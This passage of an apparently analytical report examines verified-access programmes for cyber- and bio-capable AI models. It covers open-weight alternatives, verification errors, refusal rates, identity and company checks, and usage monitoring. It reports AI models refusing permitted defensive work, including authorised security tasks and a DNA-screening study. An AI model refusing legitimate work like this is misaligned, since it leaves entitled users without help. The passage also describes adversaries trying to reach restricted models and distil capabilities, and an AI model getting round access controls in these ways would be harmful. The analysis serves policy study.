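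This counts in favour of ordinary document checks. In the theory section's examples, a well-resourced adversary does ten or a hundred times as much harm as any other. If a lone criminal with a strong model can do nearly as much, then a check that stops only poorly prepared impostors prevents more harm than those examples suggest.

### Front companies and a verification fault

None of these reports identifies a front company that had been admitted to a cyber or biology access programme. That is only weak evidence that the programmes keep such companies out. Anthropic's September report covers activity disrupted up to August 2026, before Anthropic opened its three tiers in October. A front company that used its access carefully might also escape detection.

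Adversaries could also buy access from a reseller or steal a key, so they had little reason to build a company and wait for approval unless they needed a capability that only approved users get. The lack of known cases may therefore mean that few front companies have applied. If developers close off the easier routes, more may apply.

OpenAI has acknowledged one technical issue in its own verification process. It says it corrected the issue and removed access from the affected individual accounts on Daybreak Blue, its lower tier. It apologised for "our error" and invited those users to reapply under its current requirements, without guaranteeing approval. The issue did not require users who had kept their access to verify again.

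OpenAI did not say how many accounts it removed, whether any belonged to adversaries, what had gone wrong or when. The removals suggest that the fault had let some people in without a proper check, but all of them may have been honest. An automated system can repeat the same mistake for every applicant, while a careless human reviewer makes mistakes one application at a time. The potential harm here was limited because Blue unlocks much less than OpenAI's higher tier.

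### What adversaries can do without access

An adversary who can't get past any of these checks can download an open-weight model. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that such models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, trailed the leading closed models by about the same amount on Epoch's index.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar gap with GLM-5.2 (the previous version) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has since widened.

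The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. But CAISI judged the strongest closed American models still significantly more capable overall. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

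These results may mean that screening matters little to anyone who has an alternative. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique, and all of them used models below the Fable and Mythos classes. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could do the same without applying for access, while honest applicants would still have to complete the paperwork for a restricted model.

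The other reading is that screening gives defenders time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, they will not match a capability that a developer restricts in April until about October or November. In the meantime, approved defenders can use that capability to find and repair flaws. Some adversaries evidently value newer models enough to pursue them. The criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, although it wanted the model for training.

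Both readings can be right, depending on the adversary. An extortion group that attacks poorly maintained systems may gain little from a restricted model, while a group trying to break into a well-defended network may gain a great deal. In the second case, a six-month delay gives the network's owner time to prepare.

The delay is also more useful when fixes reach users quickly. If a defender finds a flaw in May but users haven't installed the fix by November, an attacker with an open-weight model may find the same flaw. The Firefox result shows that a published fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update.

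Distillation may shorten the delay. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the cybersecurity abilities of a leading model from an American company other than Anthropic, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about cybersecurity or biology. Zhipu could therefore have shortened the delay through ordinary accounts without passing a verification check, though Anthropic does not estimate by how much.

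Open-weight models also change who applies for verified access. Adversaries who can do what they want with a downloaded model have no reason to apply, so those who do apply are more likely to need the strongest capabilities. Some honest users will also settle for a weaker, downloaded model. Adversaries' share of applicants could therefore rise or fall, depending on which group more often finds that model good enough.

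## Legitimate users who are shut out

Legitimate users can lack access to a restricted capability because the rules make them ineligible, the developer rejects them by mistake, or they never apply. Many first hear of a verification programme when an ordinary model stops partway through their work.

### Security work that ordinary models block

Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes being shut out in September. He writes a private German-language technology blog and reports security flaws to the people responsible for them. While he was using Claude Code, Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system, which was not an offensive task. Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results,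 so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. Van de Meer still supports the restriction and writes that he would have worried more if it didn't exist.

In spring 2026, the writer of the newsletter AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to explain a piece of malware that searched infected computers for the login tokens of AI coding tools, including Claude Code. Claude refused. After Anthropic approved him for its verification programme, he asked the same question and got a technical explanation.

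Anthropic had introduced these filters with Opus 4.7 in April. That month, users filed more than 30 complaints on GitHub about blocks on apparently harmless content, according to SC Media, which cites The Register. The blocked content included prompts in Russian and teaching material for cybersecurity labs. Some approved users complained that the filters still blocked them when they used the API. The complaints show that the problem was real, but they can't be used to estimate how common it was because most people who hit a block don't file a report.

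OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicts that the company's filters will affect only a very small portion of traffic, and says that flagged requests may go to a weaker model. Even if that prediction is right, the filters could still affect a large share of defenders' requests, because most people never ask a model about security. If 1 per cent of requests concerned security and a filter flagged a third of those, it would affect only 0.33 per cent of all traffic.

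### Measured refusal rates

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals using 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. Three models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. The researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal.

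The models refused most often on important defensive tasks, including system hardening (closing off weak points in a computer's settings) and malware analysis, where they refused 43.8 per cent and 34.3 per cent of requests respectively. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of requests without such words.

The models refused more often when told about the competition or the user's defensive role. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. People may mention authorisation mainly when a task sounds dangerous, so the researchers also retried the same tasks without these statements, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Some of that drop could come from asking twice, but it suggests that the models treated a claim of authorisation as a possible trick.

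These models are from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The finding on authorisation is still relevant because it supports Wybitul's argument that an honest defender needs a credential from outside the conversation.

Better filters might reduce the number of people who need to be verified. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that bans on whole topics restrict legitimate defenders too much. It proposes judging the technical substance of a request on five measures, including its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users would need to make it. Such a filter could allow common defensive tasks that only sound dangerous. Its designers would still have to decide how to handle exploit development, where requests from attackers and defenders have the same technical substance.

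### Quick approvals

Several researchers got access to Anthropic's programme with little trouble. The AppSec Santa author waited three hours and 27 minutes. A professional who simulates attacks got approval within a few days in April, according to *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Van de Meer got access after submitting a photo document, a description of his work, and links to his blog and public profiles.

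Anthropic's target for a decision was two business days in July and seven business days in early October. It is now two days for Defense Access, and an organisation that qualifies for a lower tier can use it during a longer wait for a higher one.

These accounts suggest that Anthropic's basic tier does not shut out everyone without a company, but all three applicants had published work that a reviewer could look up. AppSec Santa reports the same of other early members and concludes that Anthropic was looking for public, demonstrable work. A competent defender who has spent ten years in a hospital's IT department may have no such work to show. The quick approvals also came before Anthropic reorganised the programme into tiers in October.

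Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an approval rate. Counting public reports can't replace that figure, because security firms have announced their approvals for publicity, while people who fail have a reason to complain on a forum. Anthropic wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* in July that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered an appeal form, but it did not estimate how often this happened.

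### Refusals without a reason

OpenAI's applicants have had more trouble, judging by its public forum. The user who started the thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* had been approved, but OpenAI removed him in July 2026 because his paid plan had lapsed. He resubscribed, as OpenAI's email suggested, and submitted the identity documents it had accepted before. This time he got a message that his identity couldn't be verified or that his account was ineligible. Others reported the same message, including first-time applicants who said they had already passed the identity check run by Persona, OpenAI's verification contractor.

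The same message goes to applicants whose identity check failed, who might succeed with a clearer photograph, and to applicants whose accounts are ineligible, who waste their time by trying again. Support staff told users they could not explain or change the result.

In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved him instantly but OpenAI had refused him, although he too had passed Persona's check. He was applying for personal research. A colleague on his team got approval from OpenAI after a few attempts on different devices. If that account is accurate, the outcome depended partly on something unrelated to their work. An OpenAI staff member replied that the process did not support retries or appeals, but OpenAI's current guidance allows another attempt in some cases.

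Readers can't verify what these people say about themselves, and an impostor whom OpenAI had rightly refused could post the same complaint. Some of the refusals may also have been correct under eligibility rules the applicants didn't know about. But a process that gives no reasons makes it hard even for OpenAI to find its mistakes.

Several users in these threads moved to Claude. Being able to switch limits the harm of one developer's error, as long as the developers don't all rely on the same contractor or exclude the same people.

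### Ineligible by rule

Some legitimate users cannot be approved, however good their evidence. The rules on region, payment and organisational status exclude some of them, and OpenAI's minimum age of 18 excludes some talented young people who hunt for software flaws.

OpenAI's individual route requires a stricter login setting that is unavailable on employer-managed accounts. An employee whose company hasn't joined the programme therefore needs a personal account, a paid plan and a hardware key to apply alone. Approval of that account would still not cover the systems where the employee does most of their work.

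A legitimate user's access can depend as much on the platform they use as on who they are. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic told him to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process and said it would offer one to Enterprise customers first. Anthropic now accepts applications through participating platforms. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock must still wait for a data storage feature that Anthropic hasn't made generally available.

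A developer can switch platforms or pay for a plan, with some trouble or expense, but someone without an accepted identity document has fewer options. On OpenAI's forum, a Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there described his attempt to get verified. He bought a security key for €94 to meet the requirements, then found that the system would not accept photographs of his Estonian residence permit, even when he tried different lighting, backgrounds and angles.

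The World Bank's Identification for Development programme estimated from 2021 data that about 850 million people had no official identification. Most live in low-income countries, and very few are likely to want access to an exploit-writing model, so the figure is little help in estimating how many defenders a photo check excludes. People with unusual documents, such as refugees and long-term residents without citizenship, probably make up a larger share of the security researchers who fail the check than people with no identification.

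### Banks and governments outside the first Mythos group

The loudest complaints have come from institutions that can easily document their identity. When Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them, according to S&P Global. Reuters later reported, citing an unnamed source, that Bank of America had also taken part from the start. Other American banks got access over the following weeks.

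European institutions waited longer. Anthropic said in mid-April that British financial firms would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But Payment Expert (2026) wrote in May that, to its understanding, the testing group still included no institution based in Europe. European banks had been asking for access for weeks when the US government intervened on national security grounds. The Next Web reported that the White House was blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. It also reported that no European government had access and that euro-area finance ministers had met to discuss this.

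The European Commission looked for a way to let banks and companies test their defences with the model, according to Banking Exchange. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning to join Glasswing, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026).

Anthropic had chosen its partners by invitation, and the US government limited how many it could add. This mainly favoured organisations that were large, American and already in contact with Anthropic. These cases are not examples of paperwork favouring the rich, because a bank or an EU agency could meet any reasonable documentary requirement, and a well-funded front company would have found it just as hard to get in.

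SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that partners used Mythos to write fixes as well as find flaws, and that some checked new code with it before deploying it. Outsiders benefited from many of the fixes, since a European bank that runs an American partner's software gets the same updates as everyone else. But nobody was using Mythos to examine the bank's own code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first, and that people who had no say would suffer the consequences of anything it missed.

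Governments can also withdraw access from people who already have it. In June 2026 the US government restricted the use of Mythos 5 and of Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, protested in an open letter that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They also argued that other leading models had the same weakness that prompted the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

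During the shutdown, a defender's honesty and documents made no difference to whether they had access. About two weeks after the order, the government let a small, approved group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government had then agreed to lift the controls on both models.

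### People who never apply

None of these cases involves someone who read the requirements and gave up. One user on OpenAI's forum pays £90 a month, and the company's filters regularly flag him for auditing his own code. After his application failed, he was afraid to ask anything about security in case OpenAI closed his account. Someone with the same fear might not apply at all.

Anthropic could estimate the size of this group by counting the users whose work its filters repeatedly stop and checking how many of them apply, since its block messages have included a link to the application. It has not published such a figure. Economists have measured the effect in welfare programmes, but their results conflict.

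Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied closures of US Social Security field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office closed later. After a closure, applications fell by 10 per cent but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 per cent, so the people who dropped out were more likely to qualify than the average applicant. The effects were largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

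Suppose that 1,000 people used to apply and 500 succeeded, and that after the closure 900 apply and 420 succeed. If everyone who still applies has the same chance as before, 80 of the 100 missing applicants would have qualified, compared with half of the original applicants. Some of the lost awards may instead have belonged to people who still applied but filled in the forms badly without help. In either case, the extra burden excluded people the programme was meant to serve.

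*Self-Targeting* (Alatas et al., 2016) found that a hurdle had the opposite effect in Indonesia. In an experiment covering 400 villages, the government enrolled eligible households automatically in some villages and required households to apply in others, using the same asset test in both. The households that received money were substantially poorer where people had to apply. The researchers attribute this mainly to better-off households not applying because they expected to fail the asset test. Making the application more burdensome did not improve targeting further.

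The two studies differ in who gave up and why. Better-off Indonesian households had little chance of getting the money, so even a short trip was not worth making. The American claimants who dropped out often had a good chance, but they had lost the help they needed with a complicated form. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the remaining offices mattered more than the longer journey.

An AI programme resembles the Indonesian one only for adversaries who expect to fail. A petty criminal who would have to use a stolen passport may not bother to apply if the identity check is good. A state-backed group with a real company expects to pass, so the application does little to deter it. An independent researcher may be more like the American claimants, because he could qualify but has to work out which evidence counts, and OpenAI's support staff can't tell him why he failed. The Indonesian result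 also suggests that developers should keep the application short and rely on the check behind it, since requiring more effort from applicants brought no further improvement.

The comparison with disability claimants is limited because security researchers are far better educated than most claimants and are used to technical forms. A blocked researcher can also often do the same work more slowly with other tools, while a disabled person who is denied benefits may have no other income.

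### Customers whom banks avoid

Banks have a much longer history of refusing honest customers. In a practice called de-risking, they close or refuse whole categories of accounts to avoid a risk they could have investigated case by case. The field experiment on shell companies found that banks similarly refused customers linked to Pakistan without asking for more proof.

Charities that work in conflict zones are a common target. For *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), Eckert, Guinane and Hall surveyed American charities that operate abroad, and two-thirds reported trouble with banking services. Delayed transfers affected 37 per cent, while only about 6 per cent had lost an account. Delays and demands for paperwork were much more common than closures, but a count of refusals would miss them.

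Money-transfer firms, which migrants use to send wages home, have fared worse. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28 per cent of the firms that replied had lost access to banking services. Firms that had lost access may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

Companies often shut out legitimate users because refusing everyone who is hard to check costs less than investigating them. Investigating a small charity's partners in Syria may cost a bank more than the account will ever earn, whether or not the charity is honest. An AI developer faces the same calculation with a lone researcher who pays for a monthly subscription and comes from a country whose records its reviewers can't read.

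De-risking can also reduce oversight. Some charities in the 2017 survey had resorted to carrying cash, which is harder for authorities to trace than a bank transfer. Similarly, a researcher who can't get approval may download an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic responds to complaints about exclusion by saying that everyday secure development needs no special access. Anyone can use its general models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. Anthropic and OpenAI also point to lower access tiers open to individuals.

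The first part of this reply is right about writing and repairing software, but much less so about other defensive work. When Anthropic expanded its programme in October, it wrote that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". In July it had listed malware analysis and incident response (dealing with a break-in) as benign work that Fable 5's filters were not meant to stop, but its current rules list both among the uses of Defense Access, which requires approval. Anthropic also said in July that the filters blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

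The problem is worse during incident response. A hospital that discovers an intruder on a Saturday can't wait two days for a decision, so it benefits from Defense Access only if it applied in advance. Large organisations with security teams are more likely to have done so. Everyone else loses less if a weaker model answers instead, as happened to van de Meer, than if the request is refused completely.

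Even exempt work can trigger a filter, as it did when Van de Meer was tracking down an ordinary bug and when the OpenAI user was auditing his own code. Anthropic warns that approved users will still encounter some blocks.

The second part of the reply is stronger. Defense Access explicitly covers open-source maintainers, individual researchers and bug bounty hunters, and independent applicants have won approval within hours or days. The basic tier is a modest hurdle for them. But that tier excludes penetration testing and exploit development, and OpenAI's Blue tier adds little for the most sensitive tasks.

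Developers have also offered help that doesn't require approval for a higher tier. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October, Anthropic began sending engineers to work on site with organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The credits help maintainers who can't afford the model, and the engineers help utilities that lack specialists, but neither helps a researcher in an unsupported country pass the identity check.

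## Accuracy of identity, company and purpose checks

Government laboratories and university researchers have measured the error rates of identity checks in some detail. The evidence on company checks is less complete, and only a few small tests have examined whether reviewers can judge a customer's purpose.

### Forged documents and false faces

In a remote identity check, software usually examines a photograph of an identity document, compares the portrait on it with a selfie, and looks for signs that the selfie shows a live person and not a picture or a mask. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for each of these steps in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally.

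Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the products that examine documents did worst. Seven products had to distinguish genuine Maryland and California documents from forgeries supplied with the help of a DHS laboratory. Five accepted more forgeries than DHS's minimum standard allowed, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met the standard on both measures.

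One product rejected 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of forgeries. By the odds rule from the theory section, it would still cut the odds that an accepted applicant is a forger to about a seventh of their original level. Another rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 per cent of forgeries. Forgers would pass that check over three times as often as honest applicants, which is pool-wide adverse selection. This result shows that a strict check can favour dishonest applicants, although no developer would knowingly keep a product that rejected almost everyone.

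Matching a selfie to a document is more reliable. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that DHS tested 16 products and ten met all its minimum standards. Three products failed to match genuine users more than half the time. The median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven of the 16 kept these errors to an acceptable level. The best products rarely made them. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02 per cent.

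Liveness tests fell between the two. Active products ask the user to do something, while passive ones only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that one of 12 passive products met the minimum standard for detecting attacks. That product missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Three of the six active products met the same standard, and one of those caught every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users.

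The three parts protect against different impostors, so a developer can't multiply their error rates together. Someone using a stolen document has to get past the selfie match or the liveness test. But an impostor whose own portrait is on a forged document passes both with their real face, so only the document examination, the weakest of the three, can catch them.

Generative AI makes forged documents and false faces cheaper to produce. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that reports of suspected AI-generated media, particularly fake identity documents, had been rising since 2023. Those reports give no error rate, and the DHS results are a poor substitute because the liveness test measured attacks presented to a camera. Generated video can also reach the software as a digital file, and detecting that requires a different method.

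A developer can check a document with the authority that issued it and so rely less on its appearance. This catches a forged licence with an invented number, because the issuer has no matching record. In GAO's 2022 test, two American vendors accepted forged licences for a quantity of radioactive material that did not require this check. The check works only where the issuer offers it, and it does not detect a stolen document that is still valid.

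### Genuine people who fail

The US General Services Administration (GSA) recruited 3,991 people to measure how often complete identity checks reject genuine users. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report the results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. Participants used their own phones to photograph their identity card and take a selfie for each of five code-named products.

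| Product | Genuine users rejected | Groups outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander users |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black users and users with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

The expected range allows for chance variation and extended between 4 and 8 percentage points either side of each product's average, so a result of "none" doesn't rule out moderate differences. Three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for users with the darkest skin. Still, demographic bias is evidently not inevitable, and the choice of product affected a user's chances more than any group difference the study found.

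These rates may overstate how many people a developer would end up refusing, because participants did not learn whether they had passed and so could not retake a bad photograph. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut Marmot's rate from 10.5 to about 1.1 per cent, but a worn card or a poor camera can cause both attempts to fail. The study also left out people who gave up partway, who may have found the technology harder to use, and it tested only American documents. An applicant with a foreign residence permit, like the Russian citizen in Estonia who could not verify himself with OpenAI, could face higher error rates.

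New Zealand's experience suggests that a well-run system can do much better. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives a 0.7 per cent rejection rate for the selfie step among 148 volunteers. There were no significant differences between groups, but the sample is too small to rule out moderate ones.

False rejections matter more because forgers are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants use forged documents, and the check rejects all 20 along with 10.5 per cent of everyone else. It would reject 1,048 honest people, who would make up 98 per cent of those rejected. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that DHS research has cast doubt on the common assumption that rejected applicants are fraudulent.

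### Real people acting for someone else

Even an error-free check would admit an applicant who gives a true name but acts on someone else's behalf, as company nominees and some of the North Korean IT workers' helpers did. Such people can be easy to find. Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show*, an analysis of the British company register, mentions people in Britain whom the true owners of companies recruit through Facebook for a small fee. Better document checks therefore can't make an application cost an adversary more than hiring a willing stand-in. Using a stand-in adds some risk for the adversary because investigators can find and question a real person, but that person may know nothing about who is paying.

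### Company registers

Registers have the same limitation, and until recently many did not check identity either. Companies House, the British register, had no power to verify what companies filed, and it listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required directors to verify their identities before they can form a company. People with significant control, the British term for those who ultimately own or control a company, must follow within 14 days. Existing companies had a year to comply. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90 per cent of live companies had done so by the first anniversary. The process covered more than 12 million appointments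 and led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data.

These figures measure compliance more than accuracy. A correction may remove a false identity or just a spelling mistake, and no figure counts the impostors the requirement stopped or deterred. Companies that have not complied are not necessarily dishonest. Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that, at 11 November, 11.4 per cent were on what the register calls a route towards compliance or enforcement.

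Enforcement has only begun. Companies House had sent 983,000 non-compliance letters by May 2026, when 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default, and the first court cases came in September, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Spotlight on Corruption points out that fines reach only £2,000 even in the worst cases, which a well-funded adversary could treat as a minor expense. As of June, the government had not set a date for extending the checks to limited partnerships or companies that serve as directors of other companies, so an owner could still use one of these to avoid verifying his own identity.

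In the official survey, 86 per cent of customers found verification straightforward. Those who did not included people with unusual documents. Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* lists the common reasons for rejection as documents the system does not accept, foreign documents it does not recognise, and faults in the app. Blake Morgan's *ECCTA 2023 company directors and IDV where are we now* describes directors abroad who lacked a passport with a biometric chip or never received the text messages they needed. Applicants can instead verify through an authorised agent, which is a useful precedent for AI developers who offer no alternative to automated checks.

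Directors who struggle most with verification also belong to the group that looks riskiest in the register's data. Tax Policy Associates sampled 209,431 active companies before the new rules took effect. It treated a company as suspicious if Companies House had replaced the company's address or a director's address with a default one. Companies House does this when someone complains that the company has used an address without permission. By this measure, 1.2 per cent of companies with no British director were suspicious, compared with 0.07 per cent of the rest.

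Despite the 17-fold difference, refusing all companies run from abroad, which made up 17.8 per cent of the sample, would stop about 79 per cent of the suspicious companies but turn away roughly 82 unflagged companies for each flagged one. Address complaints miss most kinds of fraud, so some of the unflagged companies were surely dishonest. Even so, the country where a director lives is a much better reason to ask further questions than to refuse.

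The United States has moved in the opposite direction from Britain. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there subject to the requirement. The exemption covers companies like Hao Global in Texas and Janford Realtor in Florida. AI developers lost little directly, because Congress had reserved the database mainly for authorities and banks. But they now depend on what an American applicant chooses to tell them about its owners or what they can find out themselves.

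### Finding suspicious companies by computer

Researchers have tried to identify bad companies from patterns in the registers. Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues analysed the ownership of more than 3 million firms in nine European countries in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (2021). They scored each firm on whether its ownership was unusually complicated for a firm of its kind, whether it had links to high-risk countries, and whether its beneficial owners were hard to identify. Models using these scores picked out 81 per cent of sanctioned companies and 70 per cent of companies that had faced enforcement action.

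Those percentages cover only the bad companies that the models caught, not the legitimate ones they wrongly flagged. Many legitimate companies have complicated ownership, particularly in pharmaceuticals, mining and oil. The bad companies were also ones that authorities had already found. A front company with one declared owner who is secretly a nominee would score as perfectly transparent.

*Shell Companies* (Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar, 2021) used public information on 208 British companies named in corruption cases and 205 others for comparison. Its models used links such as shared directors and classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the companies correctly. About half the companies in the sample were illicit, but the proportion on a real register is far lower. If one company in 1,000 is illicit and a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of both illicit and legitimate companies, then out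 of 100,000 companies it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged companies are illicit.

A model like this can still help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it would be less useful against a newly formed front company that shares no directors or addresses with known offenders.

### Vetting a customer's purpose

A check on purpose compares what the applicant wants with what outsiders can learn about their work. Suppliers of synthetic DNA have gone furthest with such checks. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, there is agreement across recent policies that suppliers should verify every customer's identity but examine legitimacy and intended use only when an order contains a sequence of concern (one that could help someone make a dangerous organism). Most customers therefore never have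 their legitimacy or intended use examined.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could gather the evidence, because human reviewers are expensive. The study used 41 real researchers from around the world as customers and invented an order for a sequence of concern for each. Five AI models and two human experts checked whether the customer worked at the stated institution, whether the institution was a genuine life-science organisation, and whether the email address belonged to it. They also searched sanctions lists and looked for earlier work related to the order.

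The best set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, correctly decided whether to raise a concern in 90.2 per cent of cases, compared with 89.0 per cent for the humans. It cost $1.18 per customer, including human review of its findings, while human vetting alone cost $14.04. The team released a screening tool called Cliver alongside the original preprint, according to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026).

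The study covered 41 customers, too few to reliably detect differences in accuracy unless they were at least 10 to 14 percentage points. It therefore rules out a large gap but not a moderate one. The human experts were two of the researchers, who had no specific training for the task, while the team had refined the AI's instructions over several rounds. The study excluded several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the work on biosecurity grounds. Safety filters had blocked a task intended to prevent misuse, as also happens to defenders in cybersecurity.

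The AI models failed to flag a concern about Chinese customers' email addresses when they should have in 15 per cent of cases, compared with under 5 per cent for other regions. Many reputable researchers in China use personal addresses, which the study's rules treated as a warning sign but the models often accepted. Correcting this error would put more honest Chinese researchers through extra questioning, so checks that score as more accurate could also exclude more legitimate users.

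All 41 customers were honest about who they were. Acelas and colleagues added one invented customer from a fake company whose name and web address closely resembled those of a real Belgian firm. All ten AI set-ups noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the fake company as the real one. A single case can't give a detection rate, but it suggests that confirming that an institution exists is easier than confirming that the applicant belongs to it. An adversary working at a genuine laboratory would not need to imitate anyone.

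The researchers also warn that vetting from public sources favours people with a long public record. Students, technicians, new companies and scientists in poorer countries may face longer reviews. The study probably understates this problem, because the researchers found its customers through publications, patents and news stories.

NIST tested purpose checks as an honest buyer when it placed 12 orders with commercial suppliers for DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses, which it needed for reference materials. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that suppliers asked follow-up questions about nine of the orders and processed three without any. Possible reasons for the lack of questions include that the supplier did not screen the order, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. An unknown laboratory would not benefit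 from such recognition and might face more questions.

### Monitoring after admission

Usage records show whether a customer is doing what it described in its application. A developer can use them to see whether a firm approved to test a bank is examining the bank's systems or someone else's, whether the volume of work fits a team of five, and whether several supposedly unrelated accounts are pursuing the same target. The developer can also notice a change months after approval, which it could not have predicted from any admission check.

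Monitoring has caught serious adversaries, but published results don't show what share of them it catches. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign and the networks copying its models, but nobody knows how many other campaigns escaped notice.

Each month NIST makes available 1,000 test DNA sequences, of which 200 are known to be dangerous and 200 known to be safe, and DNA suppliers try to identify the dangerous ones. In July 2026 the median supplier caught about 97 per cent of them. AI developers could similarly hire testers to simulate misuse from approved accounts, then publish how much of it their monitors found and how quickly.

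Attackers who work quickly are harder to catch because monitoring has less time to notice them. Suppose a monitor has a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing an attacker. The attacker would have a 73 per cent chance of going unnoticed for three days, but only a 4 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a month. Monitoring is therefore weakest against an adversary who prepares carefully and needs the model only briefly.

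Monitoring also produces false alarms. If five of 10,000 approved users are attackers, and a monitor catches four of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it flags about 104 users, of whom 100 are innocent. Suspending them all automatically would harm honest testers, particularly small firms in the middle of a contract. Having a person review each case first would reduce that harm but give attackers more time.

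| Check | Fact established | Adversary stopped | Adversary missed | Burden on constrained users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
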